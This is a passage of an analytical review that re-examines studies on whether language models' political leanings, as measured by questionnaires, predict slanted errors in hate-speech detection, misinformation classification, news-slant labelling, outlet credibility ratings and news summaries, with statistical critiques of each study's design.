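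The results on CNN items fit the claim best, since both versions trained on right-leaning text beat both versions trained on left-leaning text. Feng and colleagues also say that training on right-leaning sources makes a model better at finding factual problems in the New York Times. But the version trained on right-leaning news classified just one more of the 158 New York Times items correctly than the version trained on left-leaning news, and the two caught the same number of false items.

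Adding up the results across outlets reduces the noise. The claim that left-leaning models are "more stringent" with right-wing media is about catching false items. Of the 111 false items from the five right-leaning outlets, the left versions caught 99 on average and the right versions 97. Of the 264 false items from left-leaning outlets, the left versions caught 211.5 on average and the right versions 213.5. Both differences are in the direction Feng and colleagues describe, but each is only two items on average.

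The results for the ten outlets also don't explain the largest effect in the study. Right Reddit had the lowest score on the test as a whole, but it did better than the other three on the items from these outlets, getting 738 of 829 correct. Its extra mistakes must therefore be among the other 5,082 of the 5,911 test items, for which there is no breakdown by source.

The "misinformation from CNN" may also include CNN articles that debunk false claims. Feng and colleagues cite William Yang Wang's *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017) for the data, but that dataset has about 12,800 short statements, and they used 29,556 items. This is exactly the number of articles in a dataset from Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues' *DeClarE* (2018), so the items probably came from there. Popat and colleagues took 3,568 claims by American political figures that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated, typed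 each one into a search engine, and kept a 100-word passage from each relevant result. They labeled each passage "true" or "false" according to the claim, so a passage from an article that debunks a false claim is labeled false.

One example that Feng and colleagues print is a passage that notes that crime in America's largest cities had been falling for two decades and criticises Donald Trump for campaigning as though the country had a crime epidemic. Its label is "fake". The left versions classified it as fake and the right versions did not, which Feng and colleagues present as a double standard in favour of Trump. But a person who read only the passage could reasonably call it accurate, so disagreeing with the label is not always a sign of leniency towards misinformation.

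The same dataset may also explain why the scores are so high. Popat and colleagues' own detector classified about 67 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones correctly, while the original RoBERTa reached a balanced accuracy of 88.8. RoBERTa is a stronger model, but the dataset also contains about eight passages for every claim. If passages about one claim ended up in both the training and the test items, a detector could do well by recognising claims from its training. The results would then depend partly on memory, and political differences in judgement would be harder to see.

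### A common cause

A strength of the experiment is that the versions differ only in the extra text. They share a starting model, labelled examples and settings, so if their errors differ by more than chance, the extra text caused the difference. The hate-speech results show such differences, at least for the large groups. Ordinary partisan writing, with the open abuse filtered out, can therefore change which mistakes a detector makes even after it has trained on 76,736 labelled posts.

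The training text changed both the models' stated opinions and their errors, so these results don't show that the change in opinions caused the change in errors. Right-wing Reddit posts differ from left-wing news in politics, but also in slang, subjects, length and how often they mention religion. Any of these differences could affect the detection of hate speech without affecting the compass score, or the reverse. Feng and colleagues also measured the compass scores before fine-tuning the models as detectors. Fine-tuning changed the models' parameters again, so the detectors that made the errors might have scored differently.

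If stated opinions predicted errors, versions with similar opinion scores should make similar errors. Feng and colleagues do not calculate a correlation between the two, and their four partisan versions would be too few to support one. With four models, an ordinary correlation must reach 0.95 or -0.95 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A rank correlation cannot be significant at that level, because the two rankings would match or reverse perfectly by chance one time in twelve.

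They could have run a stronger test with models they already had. They had split each of the six bodies of text at Trump's inauguration in January 2017 to study the effect of his presidency, and trained RoBERTa on each half. With the six versions trained on undivided text, this gave them 18 versions with compass scores. Fine-tuning a version took about 30 minutes for hate speech and 20 for misinformation. Eighteen related models would still be a modest sample, but a correlation of about 0.47 would have been enough for statistical significance, and the versions trained on centrist text would have shown how much of the effect comes from extra training of any kind.

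A more direct experiment would vary only the political position of the training text. Researchers could rewrite the same articles to argue for the opposite side, keeping the topics, length and style, and train one copy of the model on the originals and another on the rewrites. A difference in errors would be much harder to attribute to vocabulary or subject matter. This would rule out most alternative explanations, but it would not prove that the questionnaire score measures whatever caused the difference.

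### The partisan ensemble

Feng and colleagues propose reducing the problem with a *partisan ensemble*, which combines the outputs of models with different political leanings. The ensemble's balanced accuracy on hate speech was 90.21, compared with 88.78 for the best single model. On misinformation it was 90.88, compared with 88.61 for the best partisan model and 88.80 for the original model. The researchers attribute the gain to the diversity of political perspectives.

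Almost any ensemble would be somewhat more accurate than its individual detectors, though. Suppose that three detectors are each right 88.8 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would be right 96.5 per cent of the time, because it fails only when at least two detectors are wrong about the same post. Real detectors share many of their mistakes, so the gain is smaller. But the detectors don't need to differ politically, because fine-tuning the same model several times, with the examples in a different random order each time, usually produces enough variation for a vote to help.

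Feng and colleagues compare their ensemble only with single models, not with an ensemble of four separately fine-tuned copies of the original RoBERTa. If that ensemble also scored about 90.2 on hate speech, political diversity would have added nothing to the score. It would also help to compare a pair of left versions with a pair of one left and one right version.

They also do not report the ensemble's results by target group, although they built it to address unequal treatment of groups. The overall score is a poor measure of this because posts about women and Black people make up nearly half of the hate-speech test, while posts about men, white people and Christians together make up about 6 per cent. An ensemble could gain 1.4 points overall while getting worse on all three of the smaller groups.

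### From fine-tuned detectors to prompted chat models

RoBERTa was already a small model in 2023, and once fine-tuned it could only assign one kind of label. More recent studies often skip fine-tuning and ask a chat model in plain language whether a post is hateful. Debevc and colleagues did this with the same collection of posts in their role-prompt experiment, which the next section covers.

This changes the test in two ways. The same model, with the same parameters, now answers the questionnaire and does the task, so the questionnaire score at least describes the detector itself. The model also lacks tens of thousands of labelled examples defining hate speech, so it relies more on the standard it acquired in earlier training, which leaves more room for political slant than in the fine-tuned RoBERTa.

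The direction of the slant may also differ. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts as hateful under left-wing role prompts than under right-wing ones, whichever political group the posts attacked. The right-Reddit version of RoBERTa, by contrast, flagged the most posts for nine of the ten target groups.

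## Political role prompts in hate-speech and sentiment classification

A role prompt can move a model's questionnaire score across most of the political compass. It usually has much less effect on how the model sorts messages into hateful and harmless. The exception is insults against political groups, where larger models given a left-wing or right-wing role flag more attacks on their assigned side.

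### Hate speech against ten target groups

Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma and Qwen models in five political roles (libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist) and with no role. Some role prompts only named the outlook, while others spelled out its economic and social principles. The models had to decide whether a message was hate speech against a given target group. For each model and condition, the researchers drew 300 combinations of instruction, introduction, role wording and target group, all in English, and read off the probability of each answer as they had for the questionnaire.

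The political role and its wording each accounted for a standard deviation of at most 13 percentage points in the average probability of "hate" over the whole test set. The figure was close to 2 points in the least affected models. Rewording the instruction moved the average by 6 to 10 points in seven of the models and by 22 in the smallest, so a political role mattered about as much as an ordinary change of phrasing.

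Debevc and colleagues contrast this with the differences between target groups, which they measured without a role prompt and with a different statistic, AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability of hate to a randomly chosen hateful message than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Averaged over the eight models, AUC ranged from 0.57 for messages about women to 0.69 for messages about LGBTQ+ people. The order of the groups shows no political pattern. AUC was nearly as high for Christians (0.67) as for LGBTQ+ people, and it was similarly low for Black people (0.58) and white people (0.59).

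The two results are hard to compare, because a role can change what a filter flags without changing its AUC. Suppose a model gives two hateful messages probabilities of 0.42 and 0.90, and two harmless ones 0.20 and 0.45. The hateful message ranks higher in three of the four pairs of one hateful and one harmless message, so the AUC is 0.75. If a role adds 0.10 to all four probabilities, the AUC is still 0.75. But a filter that flags everything above 0.5 now flags three messages instead of one, and one of the three is harmless.

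The average over the whole test set could also hide a political effect, such as opposite shifts for hate against women and hate against men. Debevc and colleagues report results by target group only for models without a role, so their experiment can't rule this out.

### Why the questionnaire moves further

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored -2.73 on economics without a role, +6.94 when told to favour laissez-faire economics, and -7.42 when told to be a Marxist. The last two scores are more than 14 points apart on a 20-point scale.

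One likely reason is that the role description nearly supplies the answers to political questions. A model that has read a description of free-market principles needs little reasoning to disagree with a tax rise. But that description doesn't indicate whether a particular message is abusive, so the model has to rely on the message and on what it learned about hate speech in training.

The scoring also matters, because a questionnaire score adds up many answers that the role pushes in the same direction, while shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average probability of hate. The probability also changes less when the model is already confident. A change in log-odds that raises a borderline message from 50 to 73 per cent would raise a message at 98 per cent only to about 99. Debevc and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but together they make a large gap between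 the two results unsurprising.

### Sentiment towards debate topics

In a second task, the models classified 30 debate propositions from an IBM dataset as positive or negative towards their subjects. A proposal to ban something is negative towards it, whether or not the reader supports the ban. Models without a role matched the dataset's labels most often. On average, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points with centrist roles, 9.9 with left-wing roles and 11.1 with right-wing roles.

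Debevc and colleagues suggest that a strong role shifts a model's answers towards the role's view of the issue and away from what the proposition expresses. The similar losses on both sides fit this explanation better than a general advantage for either ideology. But with only 30 propositions, a ten-point loss amounts to three wrong answers, and the results for separate policy areas are based on as few as four topics.

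### Insults against political groups

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* chose its roles by their effect on the models' Political Compass Test scores. The researchers had each model take the test as each of 200,000 computer-generated descriptions of people, then kept the descriptions with the most extreme scores, including 100 from each corner of the compass. This avoids the problem Debevc and colleagues had with the authoritarian-left role, which often failed to change the stated opinions.

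The roles hardly changed accuracy on 10,000 posts from the hate-speech collection that Feng and colleagues had used. Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.0 per cent without a role and averaged 78.3 per cent with one, while Qwen 2.5 32B scored 80.8 and averaged 81.3. But the mistakes differed between roles. Llama caught 83.5 per cent of hateful posts in libertarian-left roles and 73.8 per cent in authoritarian-right roles. It also flagged more posts overall in the libertarian-left roles, 36.7 per cent against 31.5, including more harmless ones.

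The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups, all labelled hateful. The table shows the percentage of these posts that the two larger models flagged when given left-wing and right-wing roles.

| Group attacked | Llama 70B, left role | Llama 70B, right role | Qwen 32B, left role | Qwen 32B, right role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70 | 51 | 54 | 37 |
| Democrats | 65 | 49 | 50 | 44 |
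| Left-wingers | 61 | 41 | 48 | 35 |
| Communists | 69 | 55 | 51 | 39 |
| Conservatives | 54 | 62 | 43 | 51 |
| Republicans | 56 | 68 | 45 | 51 |
| Right-wingers | 63 | 76 | 44 | 50 |

A general change in strictness would move every row in the same direction, so it can't produce this pattern. For Llama 70B, left-wing roles raised the flagging of attacks on the four left-wing groups by 17 points on average and lowered it by 11 for the three right-wing groups. This equals a general increase of 3 points plus a partisan shift of 14 points, up for the left-wing groups and down for the right-wing ones. For Qwen 32B, the general increase was about 3 points and the partisan shift about 9. For the smaller Llama 8B, the general increase was about 15 points and the partisan shift only 3.

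Agreement between roles followed a similar pattern. On the general posts, Llama 70B's answers in two roles from the same corner of the compass had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for roles from different corners. On the political insults, the figures were 0.58 and 0.41.

This is the clearest evidence that a political role can create a partisan slant in moderation, but it rests on only 688 posts. They come from *SubData* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024), which combines ten hate-speech datasets into a collection of 852,433 entries. These 688 are the only entries that attack political groups, and all of them come from one Reddit dataset. There are only about 100 posts for each of the seven groups, and testing hundreds of roles on the same posts makes the averages look more precise than they are. The set also has no harmless posts, so it can't show whether a role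 makes a model wrongly remove fair criticism of its own side.

### Obedience and the model's own leaning

Someone could object that these experiments only measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that plays a conservative on the questionnaire and again in the moderation task is following its prompt both times. The matching results would then reflect the model's idea of a conservative, perhaps a stereotyped one, and would not show how its own leaning affects its work.

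Role prompts can't establish the effect of a model's own leaning. Labels also change with parts of a prompt that have nothing to do with ideology. Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Hate Personified* that two models changed their hate-speech labels in response to numbers in the prompt as well as to descriptions of a person.

But the role prompts did not tell the models to be lenient towards insults against the other side, so the models must have already learned an association between political outlook and judgements about hate speech. A model's own leaning could affect its judgements through the same association. To test this directly, researchers could give many models the political insults without a role and compare the partisan gap in their flagging with their ordinary questionnaire scores.

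The small effects on general hate speech also give some reason to expect a small effect from a model's own leaning, which is usually milder. That effect could still be larger, because training might affect moderation in ways that a short instruction doesn't.

Debevc and colleagues leave a formal correlation between compass scores and detection by target group to a later version of their paper, but their published figures allow a rough check. When given no political role, the four models with the weakest libertarian-left lean detected hate against Christians, men and white people about as often as hate against the other seven groups, with differences below 2 percentage points. The four models with the strongest lean detected hate against the other seven groups more often, by 8 to 15 points. They also wrongly flagged harmless messages about those seven groups more often, by roughly 6 to 15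 points, so their higher detection rate at least partly reflects a greater readiness to flag any message about those groups.

This is what we would expect if the questionnaire predicted moderation, but the four models with the strongest lean are also the four largest (12 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 1 to 8 billion for the others). Size could explain both results, and eight models are too few to separate its effect from that of political leaning. Part of the gap may also reflect differences in how blunt the insults against each group are.

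### The same sentence with a different target

*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) avoids that last problem by swapping the target group in otherwise identical sentences. It tested OpenAI's automated moderation system, which, according to the Manhattan Institute's web version, used a GPT-family model and dated from January 2023. The system classified some negative comments as hateful when they were about one demographic group and as acceptable when they were about another. In passages that TechStory quotes, Rozado reports that the system was often, though not always, stricter about comments on groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. It was also more permissive towards negative comments about Republicans and conservatives than about Democrats and liberals.

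The result for political parties is more useful here because it is a partisan slant in a deployed system with no role prompt. It does not show that a questionnaire score would have predicted the slant, since the moderation system was a separate classifier from ChatGPT. The classifier's training data also included sentences of this kind. A passage from OpenAI's paper, quoted by UnHerd (2022), describes templates such as "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded", which OpenAI filled with demographic groups or random objects. The choice of groups could have affected the results even if the classifier had no wider political outlook.

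Later tests of commercial services found smaller or less consistent differences. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that sentences mentioning most minorities received higher hate scores than the same sentences about dominant groups, but some of the effects were small, and OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. The study treats higher scores as bias against minorities, because a filter that reacts to their names can block harmless posts about them. Rozado treats a similar asymmetry as protection. A filter can both protect a group and block harmless posts about it, so the direction of a gap does not show which group the filter favours. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on identical hate speech and found especially large disagreements for some demographic groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*.

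The most recent test, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), used four current chat models and filled 421 sentence templates with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95 per cent on the full benchmark. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. A model could treat a sentence containing "women like you" as dislike of one person, but treat the same wording about trans people as an attack on the group. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

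A progressive questionnaire score would not predict this gap. But the seven groups don't include men, white people, Christians or supporters of any party, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the partisan difference that Rozado found.

### The same sentence with a different politician

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) applied the swap to politicians, again without role prompts. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards the person named. They excluded sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical, so the right answer should not depend on the name. They measured inconsistency as the entropy of the labels for each sentence, averaged over all sentences. Entropy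 is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as labels become more mixed.

Averaged across models, sentences received more positive labels when they named politicians of the left, centre-left or centre, and more negative labels when they named politicians of the right or far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Replacing each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country removed most of the political pattern. The remaining pattern partly followed gender and nationality, since the models rated women's names slightly higher and Russian and other non-Western names lower.

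This result answers the obedience objection more directly than any role-prompt experiment, because nobody asked the models to take a side. The slant also runs in the same direction as the left-leaning scores models usually get on political questionnaires. It was stronger in the larger versions of Llama and Qwen, and Debevc and colleagues likewise found a stronger libertarian-left lean in the larger models they tested. But Elbouanani and colleagues did not give their seven models a questionnaire, so they could not check whether the models with the most left-wing answers had the most slanted labels. The models may also have learned from news coverage that certain far-right politicians usually appear in negative stories, which would tilt the labels in the same direction even in a model with no consistent opinions on tax or abortion.

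## Labelling the slant of news articles across 26 models

Unlike Elbouanani and colleagues, Sakhawat and colleagues collected both questionnaire scores and task errors, so they could test directly whether models with more left-wing stated opinions make different political errors. Their data make a strong link unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one.

### The task

The researchers hand-picked 1,063 English-language news articles, published between October and December 2025, to cover the whole political spectrum. They gave each model only the headline and first paragraph, without the name of the outlet. The model then rated the article on a scale of -3 (far left), -2 (left), -1 (lean left), 0 (centre), +1 (lean right), +2 (right) and +3 (far right), and could use decimals. The researchers compared these ratings with the labels that the news website Ground News gives outlets.

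The directional error on an article is the model's rating minus the Ground News label, so a negative error means that the model rated the article further left than the label. The absolute error is the size of that difference, regardless of direction. If a model gives +0.5 to an article from an outlet labelled "right" (+2), the directional error is -1.5 and the absolute error is 1.5. If it also gives +0.5 to an article from a "lean left" outlet (-1), the directional error is +1.5 and the absolute error is again 1.5. Over the two articles, the mean absolute error is 1.5 but the mean directional error is zero, so a model can be quite inaccurate without tilting left or right on average.

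### Errors by label

The mean directional error across all models was -0.26, and 24 of the 26 models had a negative average. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that models often label neutral articles as left-leaning. But the overall mean covers every article in the sample, so it can't show by itself how the models labelled the neutral ones.

The labels in the sample average slightly right of centre, so a rater who ignored the text and answered "centre" every time would have a mean directional error of -0.09. Up to a third of the shift could therefore come from models defaulting to ratings near the centre.

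The table gives the results for each label, averaged over the models. The article counts are approximate because a few replies were unusable.

| Ground News label | Articles | Mean absolute error | Ratings that matched the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 3 | 1.31 | 19% |
| Left | 55 | 1.01 | 42% |
| Lean left | 311 | 0.88 | 31% |
| Centre | 353 | 0.69 | 48% |
| Lean right | 175 | 1.11 | 20% |
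| Right | 130 | 1.61 | 26% |
| Far right | 28 | 1.88 | 2% |

Overall, the models matched the label 34 per cent of the time, about as often as the rater who always answers "centre" (33 per cent). Their mean absolute error was 0.98, worse than that rater's 0.90. Either the models are poor judges of slant, or a headline and one paragraph reveal little about how Ground News rates the outlet.

The paper's abstract highlights that models recognised far-left content much more often than far-right content, 19.2 per cent of the time against 2.0. But the sample has only three far-left articles, so the 26 models gave 78 ratings of them, of which 15 were correct. About 15 of the 728 ratings of far-right articles were correct. A single easily recognised far-left article could have produced most of the difference.

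The larger categories give better evidence of an imbalance, since the models were also less accurate on "right" articles than on "left" ones. Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models less sensitive to some kinds of extremism. A simpler possibility is that the same leftward shift also caused the poorer results on "right" articles. If a model rates both "left" and "right" articles 1.3 points too close to the centre, and all its ratings then move 0.3 points to the left, its error falls to 1.0 on the "left" articles and rises to 1.6 on the "right" ones. These are almost exactly the figures in the table.

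### Labels that describe outlets

Each Ground News label is an average of an outlet's ratings from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check, and it applies to every article from that outlet. A plain report of a football match in a right-wing newspaper counts as "right", so a model that correctly rates it as having no slant has an error of -2.

The organisations do not always agree about the outlets either. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024), a study of how models respond to people who plan to use various news sources, found three outlets that AllSides places right of centre and Ad Fontes places left of centre. One of them is Newsmax, which is closer to the right, according to the study. Averaging the two ratings can place such an outlet in the centre, although neither organisation rates it there.

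A wrong label can distort a comparison of two models' absolute errors, but not of their directional errors. Suppose model A rates the football report 0 and model B rates it +2. The outlet's label is +2, but 0 describes the report better. The directional errors of A and B are -2 and 0 against the outlet's label, and 0 and +2 against the better one, so model A is two points further left in both cases. Their absolute errors are 2 and 0 against the outlet's label but 0 and 2 against the better one, so the outlet's label makes the more accurate model look worse.

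The directional error is much safer for comparing models, because a model may get a lower absolute error partly by guessing the outlet from the article's style.

### How a left-leaning rater would err

People who worry about left-leaning models usually expect them to treat left-wing writing as normal and centrist writing as right-wing. Psychologists have found a similar tendency in people, the *hostile media effect*, in which partisans see neutral coverage as biased against their own side. A left-leaning rater with either tendency would place articles too far right, which is a positive directional error.

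The models erred in the opposite direction. By this account, their errors resemble a right-leaning rater's, though nearly all the models give left-leaning answers on questionnaires.

A model could also rate articles as further left than they are because of their subject, without judging them from its own position. Models have read a great deal of text that associates subjects such as climate change and racial discrimination with left-wing politics, so they might rate a neutral report on one of these subjects as slightly left. A model with conservative opinions could learn the same association. Sakhawat and colleagues similarly suspect that the shift comes from shared labelling conventions or training data rather than each model's own politics, although they did not test this.

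So the shared shift is poor evidence that the questionnaire scores predict the direction of the errors, because a critic could have given a plausible reason for a shift in either direction before seeing the results.

### The three regressions

Sakhawat and colleagues used three regressions to test whether questionnaire scores predict errors across models. A regression fits the straight-line formula that best predicts an outcome from one or more scores. Each regression had one data point for each of the 26 models. Below, *a* is a constant, and the coefficients *b* and *c* give the change in the outcome for each extra point on a score.

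1. absolute error on far-right articles - absolute error on far-left articles = a + b × (cultural progressivism on SapplyValues)
2. directional error on centre articles = a + b × (economic equality on 8Values) + c × (social progress on 8Values)
3. absolute error on all right-of-centre articles = a + b × (economic score on the Political Compass Test)

The p-value for a coefficient is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if there were no link. It was 0.066 in the first regression, 0.244 and 0.790 for the two scores in the second, and 0.855 in the third. All four are above the usual threshold for significance, 0.05.

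The first result comes close, with a negative coefficient that corresponds to a correlation of about -0.37. Most models were worse at labelling far-right articles than far-left ones, and this gap tended to be smaller in more progressive models. If safety training had made models both more progressive and less able to recognise the far right, the gap should have been larger in the more progressive models.

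The negative sign is consistent with models judging articles from their own political positions. A more progressive model that did this would rate far-right articles as more extreme, closer to their labels, and far-left articles as more moderate than their labels. Both changes would shrink the gap. But the model should also rate other articles further right. In the published averages for the 26 models, the correlation between the progressivism score and the mean directional error on all articles is only 0.08. It falls to about zero without Microsoft's Phi-3.5, whose ratings were by far the most shifted to the left.

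The first regression also depends heavily on the three far-left articles, because each model's average error on them makes up half of the outcome. A different choice of three could change the result. The regression tests four coefficients, and if the tests are independent, the probability that at least one would have a p-value of 0.066 or lower by chance is about 24 per cent.

Differences in ability could produce the same pattern. Proprietary models scored higher on cultural progressivism than models with public parameters (4.5 against 2.6), and some of the strongest proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had the least scattered errors. A strong model might be better at recognising extreme articles on both sides, whatever its politics.

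The second regression is the best designed of the three because it uses the directional error, which wrong outlet labels distort less, and covers about 350 articles. Neither questionnaire score came close to predicting how a model rated centre articles. By the paper's definition, negative values in this regression are a shift to the left, although an appendix describes them as a shift to the right.

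### What 26 models can reveal

A study of 26 models can miss a real link, so a p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is none. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the link they are looking for, which they call 80 per cent power. With 26 models, a study reaches that power only if the true correlation is at least about 0.52. At a correlation of 0.52, questionnaire scores would account for just over a quarter of the variation in errors. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three, and reaching 80 per cent power would take about 85 models.

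Sakhawat and colleagues publish each model's economic score and its mean directional error over all articles, but do not compare the two in their regressions. Comparing them is the simplest check of the main question, and their correlation is about 0.02. The table shows six of the 26 models.

| Model | Economic score | Mean directional error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -6.54 | -0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | -4.99 | 0.00 |
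| GPT-4.1 | -4.99 | -0.36 |
| Phi-3.5 | -4.03 | -1.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | -3.97 | -0.21 |
| Grok 4 | -0.44 | -0.38 |

GPT-4.1 and its smaller version have the same economic score but make quite different errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the furthest left of the 26 models on economics and Grok 4 is the closest to the centre, but Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted articles to the left less than Grok 4 did.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for this correlation is about -0.37 to +0.41. Noise in the task is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear link, because each average comes from about a thousand articles and has a margin of error of less than 0.1 points. A strong link between economic score and overall shift is therefore unlikely among these models, but a moderate one in either direction is still possible.

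The models' opinions also vary too little for a good test. By the published scores, 25 of the 26 models (96.2 per cent) are in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass, and the other, Cohere's Command R, scored slightly on the authoritarian side. The abstract gives the share as 96.3 per cent, which equals 26 out of 27, so the researchers may have counted one entry too many.

A narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even when the underlying link is real. It is hard to tell whether height helps basketball players score if everyone on the court is about two metres tall. The standard deviation of the 26 economic scores is 1.4 points. Imagine a more varied set of models, some of them right-wing, with a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.6 between score and error. A standard correction gives the correlation to expect in the narrower sample:

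0.6 × k / √(1 - 0.6² + 0.6² × k²) ≈ 0.33, where k = 1.4 / 3

A study with 26 models would have less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33. Random error in the questionnaire scores would weaken the correlation only a little further.

The economic score is of almost no help to an editor choosing among these 26 models, whose scores fall within a narrow range. A wider range matters for finding out whether political opinions affect judgements of news at all. Researchers could widen it by adding Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored +3.0 on economics in the rewording test but was not in the news task. They could also run the news task with the role prompts that moved one Gemma model by more than 14 points.

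### How models rate the credibility of outlets

Some websites and researchers need to know how trustworthy an outlet is, as well as its political leaning. A model that rates right-leaning outlets as less trustworthy than they are could push their stories down in search results or news feeds. In this task the model rates the outlet as a whole, whereas the detectors trained on partisan text judged single items as true or false.

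Most earlier work compared models only with professional raters. For example, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared three models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, also compared models with ordinary people from different political camps. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets by name, without showing the models any articles. They used two wordings of the prompt in both English and German and repeated each prompt ten times. The expert ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the American public's ratings from a YouGov survey on trust in the media.

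The next table gives rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets. A correlation of 1 means that two raters ranked the outlets in the same order, and -1 means that they ranked them in opposite orders.

| Rater | With experts | With Democrats | With Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | -0.04 |
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.36 | -0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.80 | 0.44 | -0.01 |
| Experts | | 0.72 | -0.47 |

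All three models' ratings are closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans, and the experts' ratings show the same pattern more strongly. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent lean may come from their agreement with the experts and not from a political stance of their own.

A rough calculation gives no sign that the models favour outlets that Democrats trust beyond what the expert ratings would lead them to do. If a model copied the experts' ratings with random mistakes, its correlation with Democrats should be about its correlation with the experts multiplied by the experts' correlation with Democrats. For Llama, that would be 0.81 × 0.72, or 0.58. The same calculation for Republicans gives -0.38. Llama's actual correlations are 0.36 with Democrats and -0.24 with Republicans, so it agrees less with Democrats and disagrees less with Republicans than such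 a copy would. The same is true of the other two models.

With only 27 outlets, these figures are imprecise. A correlation has to reach about 0.38 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so Llama's -0.24 with Republicans could easily be due to chance, although the paper marks it as significant. In Germany, all three models' ratings again agreed closely with the experts' (0.86 to 0.93), but their agreement with the political camps' ratings followed no consistent left-right pattern. Llama's ratings, for example, were somewhat closer to the liberal right's than to the liberal left's.

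The models may be repeating the expert ratings from their training data. GPT-OSS's explanations mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in 1.8 per cent of cases, and Llama's did in a handful. If the models are repeating the ratings, their agreement with the experts is weak evidence that they can rate an outlet that nobody has rated. Their labels would also reproduce any political slant in the experts' ratings, whatever opinions the models state on a questionnaire.

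Wenzel Neves and colleagues did not give their three models a political questionnaire, and three models would be too few to test for a link anyway. A better test would compare ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equally good records of accuracy, because a low rating for an unreliable right-wing outlet is not evidence of slant. If models that scored further left on the questionnaire gave lower ratings to the right-leaning outlets in these pairs, the questionnaire would have predicted slant in this task.

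## Summaries of political news

A summary can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true, because the writer chooses which facts to keep and whose words to use. Suppose a tax bill would pay for new schools and cost the average family 300 dollars a year. One summary might mention only the schools, and another only the 300 dollars. A third might mention both but call the bill "a long-overdue investment", as its supporters do. Researchers call bias in the selection of facts *informational bias* and bias in the wording *lexical bias* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, *Left, Right, or Center?*, 2026).

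Checking a news summary's facts can miss political slant. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, audited 41,331 summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet made of 13,777 American news articles. On average, the source article fully supported 82.8 per cent of a summary's sentences, with no significant difference between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Yet the browsers toned down favourable coverage of Republicans nearly twice as often as unfavourable coverage.

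Researchers have measured slant in summaries against several baselines. Some compare the summaries with partisan summaries of the same article or with other outlets' reports of the same event. Others control the political make-up of the input and check whether the output matches it.

### Partisan summaries and rival reports

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, now old, wrote an ordinary summary of each article, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained one classifier to tell the ordinary summaries from the pro-Democratic ones, and another to tell them from the pro-Republican ones. A classifier that can't tell two kinds of summary apart is right about half the time. The difference between the two accuracies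 gives a polarization index:

index = accuracy (pro-Democratic or ordinary?) - accuracy (pro-Republican or ordinary?)

If the accuracies are 55 and 60 per cent, the index is -5 points, which means the ordinary summaries are harder to tell from the Democratic ones. The index was negative in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic, with an average of -2.8 points. The most negative value was -9.5, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns. Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged almost zero.

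This is weak evidence of slant in the ordinary summaries. If a model exaggerates more when told to write for Republicans, the index is negative even if its ordinary summaries are balanced. The articles also came from Google News with no attempt to balance outlets, so if the collection leaned left, a faithful summary would resemble the Democratic version too. The differences are also small, as the classifiers averaged only 55 and 58 per cent, not far above guessing.

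Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, reduced the problem of slanted sources by starting from centrist reports. They took 1,018 events that left, centre and right outlets had all covered, and asked four models for a neutral summary of the centre outlet's report. They then measured how similar each summary was to the left and right outlets' reports. For this, an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents its content. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

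similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

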